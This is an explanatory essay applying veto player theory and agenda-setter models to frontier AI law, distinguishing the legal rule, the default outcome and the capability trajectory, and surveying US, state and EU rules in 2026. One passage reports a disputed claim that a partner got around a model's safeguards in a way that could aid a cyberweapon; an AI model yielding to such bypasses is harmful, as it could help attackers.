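# Veto player theory and what counts as the status quo in AI policy

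## How veto players keep policy stable

Veto player theory is an account from comparative politics of when governments can change their laws. George Tsebelis, a political scientist who worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it in the 1990s. He argued that a law becomes harder to change as more actors must agree to the change and as their preferences grow further apart. Many actors can block a law on frontier AI, but it is unclear what they preserve by doing so, because the technology may keep changing while the law stays the same.

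Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train with very large amounts of computing power. A law on frontier AI might require a license before training or safety tests before release. The effect of a veto on such a law depends on who holds the veto and what they want, and Tsebelis has terms for most of these factors.

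### Who can say no

Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, defines a veto player as any individual or collective actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. For now, the status quo is the law in force, though he concedes in a footnote that "default outcome" would be more exact. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, had already sorted veto players into institutional and partisan ones. Institutional veto players get their power from a constitution. In the United States they are the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president, so a federal law on AI needs the agreement of all three, unless two thirds of each chamber override the president. Partisan veto players are the parties in a coalition government, each of which can hold up a bill by threatening to leave. "We could stop everything we did not like," said a leader of the Danish liberal party,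 which sat in such a coalition.

A chamber or a president has a firmer veto than a coalition party does. A bill becomes law if the House, the Senate and the president agree, and fails if any of them refuses, unless Congress overrides the president's veto. A coalition's parties may all agree and still lose the vote because their own members rebel. And if a coalition has more parties than it needs for a majority, the others can outvote the smallest. Tsebelis still counts every coalition party as a veto player because, he argues, ignoring a partner is politically damaging. That choice matters when other scholars test the theory.

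Tsebelis also counts veto players that are not named in a constitution. Powerful interest groups can be veto players in the policy areas that concern them, and so can an army or a well-placed individual. He gives the example of the chair of the Senate's armed services committee, who blocked a nomination by President Bush and a policy of President Clinton. Tsebelis leaves such actors out when he compares whole countries, because he expects their effects to cancel out across many issues, but he writes that a case study must include them all. AI law is a single policy area, so a count that includes only the House, the Senate and the president may miss some veto players.

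### A law at 1 on a scale of 10

Suppose a single scale from 0 to 10 measures how strictly the law treats frontier AI. At 0 developers may do as they please, at 10 nobody may train a frontier model, and the law now stands at 1. Three veto players have ideal points, the policies they like best, at 3, 6 and 8. Each prefers whichever of two policies is closer to its ideal point.

The player at 3 is two units from the present law, so it will accept any law less than two units from 3, or between 1 and 5. In general, a player with ideal point *x*, facing a status quo *x*₀, accepts any policy between *x*₀ and 2*x* − *x*₀. The far limits for the players at 6 and 8 are 11 and 15, both beyond the end of the scale, so these two would accept any law stricter than the present one. The winset is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the status quo. Here it runs from 1 to 5, because all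 three players want a stricter law and the least demanding of them sets the upper limit.

The core is the set of policies that nobody can change without making at least one veto player worse off. Ganghof (2003) calls this the Pareto set in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*. In the example, the core runs from 3 to 8, the positions of the outermost players. If the law had started at 4, the player at 3 would have refused anything stricter and the other two would have refused anything laxer. The winset would have been empty, so the law would have stayed at 4.

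A fourth veto player at 1.5, who finds the present law nearly right, would have a far limit of 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2, so the winset would shrink to the stretch between 1 and 2. A fourth player at 5 would leave the winset unchanged, because its far limit is 9 and it would reject no proposal that the player at 3 accepts. Tsebelis calls such a player absorbed. His 1995 article applied absorption only to institutions of identical political composition, such as two chambers with the same majority. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) extends it to any player inside the core of the others, with a short proof. Suppose that all the others prefer some new policy to the status quo and the player inside their core does not. The line that divides the points nearer to the new policy from the points nearer to the status quo would then have all the others on one side and that player on the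 other, so the player could not be inside their core.

The agenda setter is the veto player who makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the others. It picks whatever it likes best within the winset.

| Veto players at | Core | Winset of a law at 1 | What each agenda setter would propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 8 | 3 to 8 | 1 to 5 | The player at 3 proposes 3; the others propose just under 5 |
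| 1.5, 3, 6, 8 | 1.5 to 8 | 1 to 2 | The player at 1.5 proposes 1.5; the others propose just under 2 |
| 3, 5, 6, 8 | 3 to 8 | 1 to 5 | The player at 3 proposes 3; the others propose just under 5 |

With three players, controlling the agenda can change the outcome by up to two points on the scale. Once the player at 1.5 joins, it can change the outcome by only half a point. Tsebelis concludes more generally that agenda power shrinks as policy gets harder to change, and that who controls the agenda doesn't matter when no change is possible.

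Counting veto players can thus be badly misleading. Adding a player at 1.5 or at 5 brings the number to four, but only the player at 1.5 changes which policies can replace the law. A new player's effect also depends on where the law stands. A player added at 9 would change nothing while the law is at 1, but if the law were at 10, the same player would shrink the winset from between 6 and 10 to between 8 and 10.

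In France, a right-wing parliamentary majority tried to govern by ordinances, which need the president's signature, but President Mitterrand, a Socialist, refused to sign them. The majority then passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. If the president had come from its own camp, the majority would not have needed to switch to ordinary laws, because the president's veto would have been absorbed.

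### From the winset to policy stability

Policy stability is the difficulty of making a significant change to the status quo, and Tsebelis uses the size of the winset as a proxy for it. A large winset contains more policies that can beat the current law, so one of them is more likely to also meet an outside constraint, such as a budget. A small winset allows only small changes, and the players may not pursue them if bargaining takes a lot of time or effort. In the example, three players could move the law from 1 to almost 5. With the fourth player at 1.5, they could move it less than one point, which might not be worth a year of negotiation.

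Tsebelis derives three propositions in the 1995 article. The first two are that the winset never grows when a veto player is added or when veto players move further apart along the same line. The third concerns collective players, such as a chamber that decides by majority vote, and it matters only when policy has more than one dimension. On a single scale, a chamber behaves much like its middle member. With two dimensions (how strictly to test models, say, and how much liability to place on developers), a chamber has no exact ideal point, and different majorities can form around different packages. Tsebelis borrows a result from the mathematics of voting, which shows that the policies some majority prefers to the status quo all lie within a circle of radius *d* + 2*r*. Here *d* is the distance from the center of the chamber's opinion to the status quo, and *r* measures how loosely the members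 are arranged around that center. A divided chamber has a larger *r* and can accept more changes. Internal cohesion therefore makes policy more stable, contrary to the intuition that disciplined parties get things done. Tsebelis uses the extra room for change in a divided chamber to explain how small changes to American health care could pass after President Clinton's ambitious plan had failed.

Removing vetoes should make policy easier to change, and Tsebelis's best illustration comes from the European Union. For years each government could block a decision in the Council of Ministers, even where the treaties allowed majority voting. The Single European Act, which the members signed in the 1980s, brought qualified majority voting into use. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and Tsebelis credits the new rule with completing the single market within five years. The result fits his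 prediction, but it is only one case, and governments willing to give up their vetoes presumably wanted the laws as well.

Many veto players with distant ideal points guarantee policy stability, but having only one veto player does not guarantee change, since a government free to change the law may be content with it.

### Stability without a direction

The model so far favors neither lax nor strict law, because the same sort of veto that preserved a permissive law can also preserve a strict one. If the three players stay at 3, 6 and 8 but the law moves from 1 to 9, all three want it relaxed. The player at 8 accepts the smallest range of changes, so the winset runs from 7 to 9. Adding a fourth player at 8.8 narrows the winset to between 8.6 and 9.

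This is why Tsebelis predicts how far policy can move but usually not where it will go. He writes that institutions are "like shells" and that what they produce depends on who occupies them. In his account, having many veto players keeps large budget deficits large and small ones small. There is also a practical obstacle, since predicting the winning policy requires knowing who sets the agenda and exactly what they prefer. This is often unclear, especially when the agenda setter is a committee or a cabinet. In *Veto Players*, a textbook chapter on formal models, Gehlbach (2013) likewise argues that the number and divergence of veto players are enough to predict stability, but that predicting the policy itself requires knowing the order of moves. Tsebelis adds that stability has its own effects, such as giving agencies and courts more room to act independently.

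Tsebelis takes no side on whether policy stability is good. Political scientists tend to praise systems that respond quickly to new problems, while many economists praise systems that can bind themselves not to interfere. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual reading of the theory, that more veto players bring more commitment and less capacity to adapt. Tsebelis thinks the value of stability depends on the status quo, which could be the French old regime, apartheid South Africa, or an established set of civil rights. People who like the status quo will like stability, and he remarks, "I have been surprised by how often people ignore this tautology." In AI policy, two people can therefore agree on every veto in Washington and still disagree about whom the vetoes help, if one takes the status quo to be existing law and the other takes it to be the growth of the technology.

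### The labor-law test

The best-known direct test is Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999), which examines laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Tsebelis collected them from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labor law. As he expected, governments whose parties stood further apart produced fewer significant laws, while governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors produced more. In the book he adds that countries with many veto players pass more laws overall but fewer significant ones.

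The sample was small, at 75 significant laws, and so was the effect. By Ganghof's reading, the most divided government produced on average about one fewer labor law than a single-party government. The relationship is no longer statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of these had been in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

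Later tests gave mixed results. Becher (2009), in *Constraining Ministerial Power*, studied labor market reforms in industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players do constrain ministers. *No Irish Need Apply* (2010), by Conley and Bekafigo, examined significant Irish laws over half a century and found a poor fit with the theory's basic tenets. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) ran the largest test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, coding some 5,600 reform measures in thirteen countries over twenty years. Across all governments, ideological distance between the governing parties had no detectable effect. It did have an effect in minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority if any party left. Their predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to about 14 as the distance went from its lowest to its highest value. Reforms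 were also more frequent during recessions and under governments that differed sharply from their predecessors.

The pattern suggests that veto players keep policy stable when they can actually block changes, and that Tsebelis was wrong to treat every coalition party as having a veto. If so, the theory should apply fairly well to American AI law, where the constitution establishes who the veto players are. But this is an inference from European cabinets, and none of these tests looked at laws on a fast-moving technology.

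### What veto players want, and why

Ganghof's deeper objection is to how preferences are measured. Tsebelis used expert judgments to place parties on a general left-right scale, and those scores did not change over time. He also had to assume that a single dimension was enough, yet that the status quo did not lie on it. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, readers would have blamed the scores rather than the theory. Because the test could not have refuted the theory, it cannot confirm it either, and he concludes that veto player theory may be better thought of as a coherent framework than as a testable theory. The problem is at least as great for AI, where a party's general left-right position may reveal little about its views on licensing a model. The positions 3, 6 and 8 in the example are stipulated. Real positions would need evidence other than the votes being explained, because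 a scholar who infers preferences from the outcome can find a veto behind any bill that stalls.

The sharpest case in Ganghof's review concerns taxes. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and Hallerberg and Basinger found that cuts were smaller where there was more than one veto player. The Labor governments of Australia and New Zealand made some of the boldest cuts, although they did not in principle favor tax relief for the rich. Tsebelis commented that once they had decided to cut, partisanship was immaterial. Ganghof calls this question-begging because it doesn't explain why left-wing parties decided to cut. He argues that the American reform changed what finance ministers believed about the effects of tax rates. But if beliefs converged across countries, they probably converged within each country too, and then the number of veto players would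 hardly matter. Australia fits his account, since its reform passed even though the Senate could have vetoed it.

The argument depends on a distinction that Tsebelis does not draw between policy preferences, which rank possible laws, and outcome preferences, which rank states of the world, such as faster growth or fewer accidents. Politicians mostly care about outcomes (and about keeping their seats, which Ganghof calls positional preferences), and they judge a law by what they believe it will do. Two actors can therefore want the same outcome and disagree about the law. German parties and German constitutional judges all accept the principle that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But the parties have to balance budgets and win elections, and they nearly always end up favoring unequal rates, while the judges look for what they can defend in law and may insist on equal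 ones. Tsebelis expects courts to be absorbed in most cases because parties choose the judges, but in German tax policy the court became a veto player that mattered.

Positional preferences can also make a player veto more laws. In the standard model, the player at 3 accepts a law at 4.9 because it is slightly closer than the current law at 1. An opposition party in that position might refuse because the government would take the credit. Ganghof captures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal point that a player will tolerate in a new law, divided by the current law's distance from that point. Tsebelis in effect sets the ratio at 1. If the ratio is 0.6, the player at 3 rejects any law above 4.2.

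A change in beliefs can loosen a veto far more than that. Suppose the player at 3 thinks frontier models are fairly safe and strict rules would greatly reduce growth. After a serious accident, it decides the risk is much larger and moves to 7, though it values safety and growth just as it did before. There are still three veto players and the law is still at 1, but the players are now at 6, 7 and 8. They all prefer every point on the scale above 1 to the present law, so an agenda setter can get its own ideal point passed.

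## Three meanings of "status quo": the rule, the default outcome and the trajectory

After the accident in the last example, the law is still at 1, so by Tsebelis's usual definition the status quo has not changed. He introduces the term as "the (legislative) status quo", which ties it to the laws in force. He concedes that "default outcome" would be more exact, but keeps his term because the default is usually the status quo.

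Tsebelis's evidence for "usually" comes from parliamentary procedure. Some countries require a last vote between the amended bill and the existing law. Parliaments held such a vote 73 percent of the time in Herbert Döring's data on 541 bills in eighteen West European countries. Elsewhere the rules or a separate vote determine the default, and Tsebelis expects a majority that foresees a bad result to abandon the bill beforehand. So members who dislike a bill can normally keep the present law for now. But a law may have an expiry date, and even a permanent law may have different effects next year.

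### One rule, changing outcomes

Let *x* be the rule in force and *s*(*t*) the state of the world at time *t*, meaning everything relevant that the rule does not fix, such as prices or the power of computers. The outcome is then

*y*(*t*) = *f*(*x*, *s*(*t*)),

where *f* describes how the rule and the circumstances together produce the results that people care about. A minimum wage fixed in dollars, for example, buys less as prices rise. If *x* and *s* are both numbers, the rate at which the outcome changes has two parts:

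d*y*/d*t* = (∂*f*/∂*x*)(d*x*/d*t*) + (∂*f*/∂*s*)(d*s*/d*t*).

A successful veto keeps *x* where it is, so the first part is zero. The second part can be as large as before.

Suppose the yearly harm from frontier AI is *y* = *s*(10 − *x*)/10, where *s* measures capability and *x* is the strictness of the law on the scale from 0 to 10. This illustrative formula leaves out the benefits. With the law at 1 and capability at 10, harm is 9. If capability doubles to 20 and then to 40, harm rises to 18 and then 36, even though the law hasn't changed. To hold harm at 9, the veto players would have to tighten the law to 5.5 and then to 7.75.

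The legal baseline, which is 1 in this example, is the rule in force at a given moment, including the permission to do whatever no rule forbids. The default outcome is what takes effect if the veto players fail to agree. If the law is permanent, the default is also a law at 1, but if the law expires next year, the default is whatever replaces it. The trajectory is the path events follow under the default, and here it takes harm from 9 to 18 to 36. The scaling trajectory underlies this path. It is the continuing growth in computing power, investment and capability at the AI frontier, and it belongs to *s*(*t*).

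Tsebelis allows for *s*(*t*) to change before any law does when he discusses whether policy stability is desirable. He writes that a government's ability to act quickly is useful when an outside shock disturbs a process that was going well, as the oil shock disturbed growth in the 1970s. If the shock is beneficial, as a higher oil price is for an oil-producing country, it may be better for the government to commit to not interfering.

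The default can also change without a new statute. Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, points out that the president can direct federal agencies to start new policies and then veto any bill to reverse them. His example is waterboarding, which the CIA began using on terrorism suspects. In 2008, Congress passed a bill to ban the practice, President Bush vetoed it, and Congress failed to override him.

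### A constant deficit and a growing debt

Many economists had argued that divided governments run larger deficits because each partner demands a share of the budget. Tsebelis replied that many veto players preserve the existing deficit, whether large, as in Italy, or small, as in Switzerland and Germany. He also expects the composition of the budget to change less in countries with many veto players, which rely more on an "automatic pilot".

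A deficit, though, is an outcome. Parliaments set tax rates, pensions and salaries, but the size of the deficit depends partly on how the economy performs. In the notation above, Tsebelis has moved from *x* to *y*, which matters because a deficit adds to the debt.

Suppose the veto players in one country cannot agree to change a yearly deficit of 5, and those in another cannot agree to change a yearly deficit of 1. If both countries start with no debt, the first owes 5, 10 and then 15, while the second owes 1, 2 and then 3. Policy is equally stable in both, but the difference between their debts grows from 4 after the first year to 12 after the third, because the vetoes keep each deficit in place and each deficit adds to the debt every year.

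Interest can also make the deficit grow. If a government starts with no debt, pays 4 percent interest on what it borrows, and has tax and spending laws that leave a gap of 5 a year before interest, its deficit is 5.2 in the second year and about 5.4 in the third. Even if the deficit stays at 5, the debt reaches 50 after ten years, and a legislator considering a compromise then may judge the same tax law quite differently than in the first year. The growing debt is not necessarily a growing problem, though, since national income may grow faster.

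Permission to train frontier models resembles the constant deficit. It stays the same every year, but developers start each new model with the chips, data centers and methods they have accumulated.

### How a bad default helps the agenda setter

The standard model of defaults is older than veto player theory. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, considered local referendums on public spending. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and voters can only approve or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the law sets in advance and the official cannot change. Romer and Rosenthal call this level the status quo, even where it is zero and the district spent a great deal the year before.

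They assume that the official wants the largest budget that can pass. Suppose the decisive voter wants to spend $6 million and prefers whichever of two amounts is closer to that. If the fallback is $5 million, this voter will accept up to $7 million. The limit rises to $9 million if the fallback is $3 million, and to $12 million, twice what the voter wants, if it is zero. If the fallback is already $6 million or more, the official cannot get any increase.

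More generally, as long as the fallback is below the median voter's preferred amount, lowering it never reduces the budget that the official can get passed. The proof assumes that each voter has one favorite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. A voter who prefers a large budget to a smaller fallback will then also prefer it to an even lower one, so the official cannot lose votes when the fallback drops.

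It follows that most voters may be better off if the official can impose some taxes without asking them, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. That power raises the fallback and so weakens the threat. They drew a similar lesson about a bill then before Congress, which would have made federal programs justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. Its supporters wanted to eliminate waste, but Romer and Rosenthal thought the threat of a zero budget might help agencies get more money for programs that most legislators wanted to keep.

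Miller (2000), in *Veto Games*, applies the same reasoning to the president. He defines the status quo, or reversion point, as the outcome if no bill becomes law, and expects it to be extreme for bills that fund the government. A veto gives a player the most influence when that player finds the default outcome acceptable. If that outcome is far from what the president wants, the president will sign almost anything Congress is likely to pass, so the veto has little influence.

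Oregon's school budgets provided a good test, because each district's fallback depended on its finances in 1916. A district could raise a base amount from that year, increased by 6 percent annually, without asking its voters. By 1971, a base of $10,000 would have grown to about $247,000, but many districts had a low base or none. Officials in 1971 could not control these amounts, although a district that was rich in 1916 may still have been rich.

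In *If at First You Don't Succeed*, Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) studied 111 Oregon school districts that held budget votes in 1971. Earlier estimates had shown that a model that included the fallback explained spending better than one based only on the median voter's wishes. The official's leverage was strongest where the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. In some districts, schools closed for several months after voters refused to approve a budget.

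The officials knew less about their voters than the basic model assumes. An official who knew exactly what voters would accept would never lose, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first vote. Another 25 passed one at the second vote, 13 at the third and 4 at the fourth. Some defeats may have been calculated risks, since an official with several attempts has reason to start high. Ladha and colleagues found no evidence that officials learned from a defeat. They also found that voters overlooked state aid their district would receive anyway, and so thought the fallback was worse than it was. This strengthened the official's position.

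Oregon then changed the default. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as much as in the previous year, before adjusting for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the model again and found that the new "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal worked on both tests of their own model, but the second result is harder to explain by lasting differences between rich and poor districts.

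### Spending that lapses and spending that continues

The federal budget contains both kinds of default. Discretionary programs get no money unless Congress renews their funding, usually every year, while mandatory programs such as Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, continue until Congress changes the law. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) compares the two in a model where two parties repeatedly divide a fixed budget between a public good and payments to particular groups. In the model, mandatory programs lead to more spending on the public good. They also leave both parties better off on average if the parties are patient, do not disagree too strongly, and cannot expect to stay in power for long.

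The default outcome affects what parties can agree on. Suppose one party wants to spend 2 on a public good, the other wants to spend 5, and both must agree. If spending falls to zero without an agreement, the result depends on who makes the proposal. The first party can propose 2 and get it, while the second can propose 4 and get it, because the first finds 4 just as good as zero. If spending instead continues at 3 without an agreement, it stays there, because any increase hurts the first party and any cut hurts the second.

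A continuing program is less useful when circumstances change. If a recession raises the parties' preferred amounts to 2.5 and 6, spending stays at 3, although both now want to spend more than before. *Efficiency of Flexible Budgetary Institutions* (Bowen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) calls this "gridlock" and calls the dependence on who makes the proposal "political risk". In the paper's model, a program that continues unchanged usually suffers from one of these problems when the parties' preferences change over time.

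Their remedy is a rule that adjusts to the state of the world. Since 1971, American unemployment insurance has provided extra weeks of benefits when unemployment is high. In ancient Egypt, the tax rate depended on how far the Nile flooded. The legal text stays the same while its requirements change, so the rule is a function *x*(*s*) of the state *s* instead of a fixed number. In their model, the first party to make a proposal chooses an efficient rule of this kind, and no later party can find a replacement that both prefer. An AI law could similarly require more tests of a model as its capabilities increase. This might keep harm roughly constant without a new vote, if the drafters had chosen the right measure of capability.

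### The 2001 tax cuts

When a law is due to expire, the default outcome differs from the rule in force. The tax cuts that Congress passed in 2001, under President George W. Bush, were due to expire at the end of 2010. In the summer of 2010, the rule was the lower tax rates, but the default outcome for 2011 was a return to higher rates. The trajectory was what would happen to incomes, revenue and the national debt once the higher rates applied, which also depended on how quickly the economy recovered from a deep recession.

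To simplify, suppose a single tax rate of 35 percent is due to return to 40 percent the next year, and one veto player wants 35 while the other wants 40. They will not agree on a new law, so the rate will rise to 40. An observer who took the status quo to be the rate in force would wrongly predict 35. The winset is empty whether the status quo is 35 or 40, so its size alone does not reveal the mistake.

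The political scientist Henry Farrell made a similar point in *Political Veto Points and the Politics of Drift* (2010), a few months before the deadline. Republicans had used a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets a minority block a bill, and had accepted the expiry dates as part of the arrangement. Farrell argued that this might have been a mistake, because those who wanted to keep the cuts now had to pass a new law. If the cuts had been smaller but had no expiry date, their opponents would have needed a new law to end them.

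Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson had predicted the reverse in their book *Off Center*. They expected the expiry dates to help the tax cutters, because wealthy taxpayers would fight to keep benefits they already had and politicians would hesitate to take them away. Their forecast was more accurate. Congress extended the cuts for two years in December 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013.

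The default still matters despite that result. If all the cuts had expired, taxes would also have risen for middle-income households, which most Democrats wanted to avoid. The two-player example leaves this out because one player gets exactly what it wants if the law expires. When both sides dislike the default, they have room for a deal, and the side that can better tolerate a deadlock has more bargaining power. Hacker and Pierson were right that current benefits create political pressure, but they were predicting what the players would want, while Farrell was describing who needed to get a law passed.

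### Can a trajectory be a status quo?

A serious objection to calling a trajectory a status quo is that nobody enacts it. Legislators can vote to keep a tax rate or let it expire, but they cannot vote for AI capability to double. Tsebelis begins his analysis with "legislation and legislating", and the points in his winset are possible laws, which can be compared by their positions on a policy scale. A growth curve has no position on that scale, so someone who calls the growth of AI the status quo seems to have confused a policy with the conditions around it.

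The objection is right about the scale. The law is still at 1 when capability doubles, and moving it would misdescribe what Congress has done. But if veto players judge a law by its expected effects, as Ganghof argues, they also have to consider what will happen if they reject every alternative.

In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, the default is an old bridge rather than a law. A highway department proposes to replace the bridge, and voters compare the plan with the bridge they already have. In the model, the better the old bridge serves a voter, the less that voter will agree to spend on a new one. If the bridge rusts, the default gets worse without any vote, and the department can get a larger budget approved.

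Expected future payoffs can matter in the same way. In Bowen and colleagues' 2016 model, each party adds its present payoff from a proposal to its discounted expected later payoff, and compares the total with what it would get by refusing. Suppose that, as capability grows, the present AI law would cause a veto player a loss of 1 this year, 2 next year and 4 the year after. A stricter law would cause the same player a loss of 2 every year, mostly from lost economic growth. A player who considers only this year will reject the stricter law.

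A player who looks three years ahead and weights each year at 0.9 times the one before will accept the stricter law, because its total loss is 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42, compared with 1 + 1.8 + 3.24 = 6.04 for the present law. If the weight falls by half each year instead, the totals are 3.5 for the stricter law and 3 for the present one, so the player rejects the stricter law again. The trajectory is the same in every case, but how much it affects the decision depends on the player's patience.

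The trajectory therefore affects the model through the players' preferences. In the earlier example, a player who wants to keep yearly harm at 9, whatever the cost, has an ideal law at 1 when capability is 10, at 5.5 when it is 20 and at 7.75 when it is 40. The player first defends the existing law and later wants to replace it, even though the outcome it wants stays the same.

A weakness of this reply is that the players have to forecast the trajectory. Oregon's voters misjudged the state aid in their own district's budget, and AI is much harder to forecast. Two legislators may read the same law and want the same outcome, yet disagree about the default because one expects rapid progress and the other does not. A scholar then cannot use a single trajectory for both of them. Inferring their forecasts from their votes would bring back the circularity that Ganghof criticized.

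A veto protects the trajectory only if the proposed law would have changed it. In the harm example, a stricter law reduces the harm at each level of capability but does not slow the growth of capability. If a veto blocks a move from 1 to 5.5 when capability is 20, yearly harm stays at 18 instead of falling to 9. But capability would have grown from 10 to 20 either way, so the veto did not protect that growth. Vetoing a limit on training would protect it if the limit would have slowed developers and others would not have made up the difference.

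## The legal baseline and the scaling trajectory at the end of 2026

In December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union limits the size of the models companies may train. Their laws require some disclosure and, in some circumstances, let officials block a release. These duties and powers are the legal baseline that a proposal for stricter law has to beat.

### Voluntary federal rules

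Congress has passed no statute specifically on the development of frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, including one that would require incident reports and outside audits, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The strongest federal drafts, which would let the government block dangerous models, were still proposals in December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

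The main federal policy is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the arrangement would therefore leave gaps if major developers declined to take part.

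The White House completed the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models it covered. The framework does exclude open models, whose weights anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

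In September six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also signed an accord with the White House. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for their technical controls a month later. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

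### A letter that withdrew two models

On June 12, ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get an export license before giving any foreign person access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. This episode complicates the description "little regulation," which otherwise seems accurate on this account.

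Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it needed no new statute. It used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately, without the usual public consultation. Just Security, a legal journal, noted that Commerce had often sent such letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

The order's legality depends on several contested steps, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had to treat the model itself as controlled technology, which it had never done before. It also had to treat remote use of a model as an export, although it had concluded in three advisory opinions that remote access to cloud software is not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export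 law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to justify a restriction on foreigners everywhere.

Rozenshtein still finds the authority plausible, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's answers might include such information about cyberattacks. The facts are disputed too. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could find. A customer has sued to overturn the order. On June 26, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5 but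 not for Fable 5.

A federal statute needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, but in this case a single department stopped two models without asking Congress. The legal baseline therefore includes powers that Congress has already delegated, even if nobody expected officials to use them on AI. Counting only the veto players on new legislation omits these powers, much as it would omit the president's power, which Cameron describes, to start a policy and then veto its repeal.

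### Permission or approval

Under a permissive default, an activity is allowed until a law forbids it, while an approval default forbids it until an authority permits it. If officials do nothing, a developer can release its model under a permissive default but has to wait under an approval default.

Federal statutes allow developers to release frontier models by default, but OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events to argue that the voluntary framework is "'voluntary' in name only". A CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access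 to frontier AI models* (2026), describes officials choosing which companies get early access, but also quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves releases.

The Center for American Progress is an advocacy group that opposes the administration, and its article was written by Conner, who also raised the open questions about the framework. The article's strongest evidence, though, is OpenAI's own statement that the government had requested the limited launch. It remains uncertain whether the government would have punished a refusal. If OpenAI expected a letter like Anthropic's, its legal right to release the model gave it little practical freedom.

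Even government approval may not have been dependable. A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval before launching the model on June 9. Commerce sent its letter three days later. The largest American developers now work under something close to an approval default for their most capable closed models, though no statute sets the standard. Developers of open models still have a permissive default.

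### State law, European law and liability

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. Developers do not need California's permission to train or release a model.

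New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force in December 2026, but it is part of the default outcome for January because it takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless someone acts to stop it. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul, whose signature the bill needed, negotiated amendments that removed the ban, so the law adds disclosure duties but does not give the state power to stop a release.

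The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU. A July amendment delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which are a different part of the law. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. "Little regulation" is therefore wrong as a description of Europe, although the Commission cannot stop a company from training a model in Texas or selling it there.

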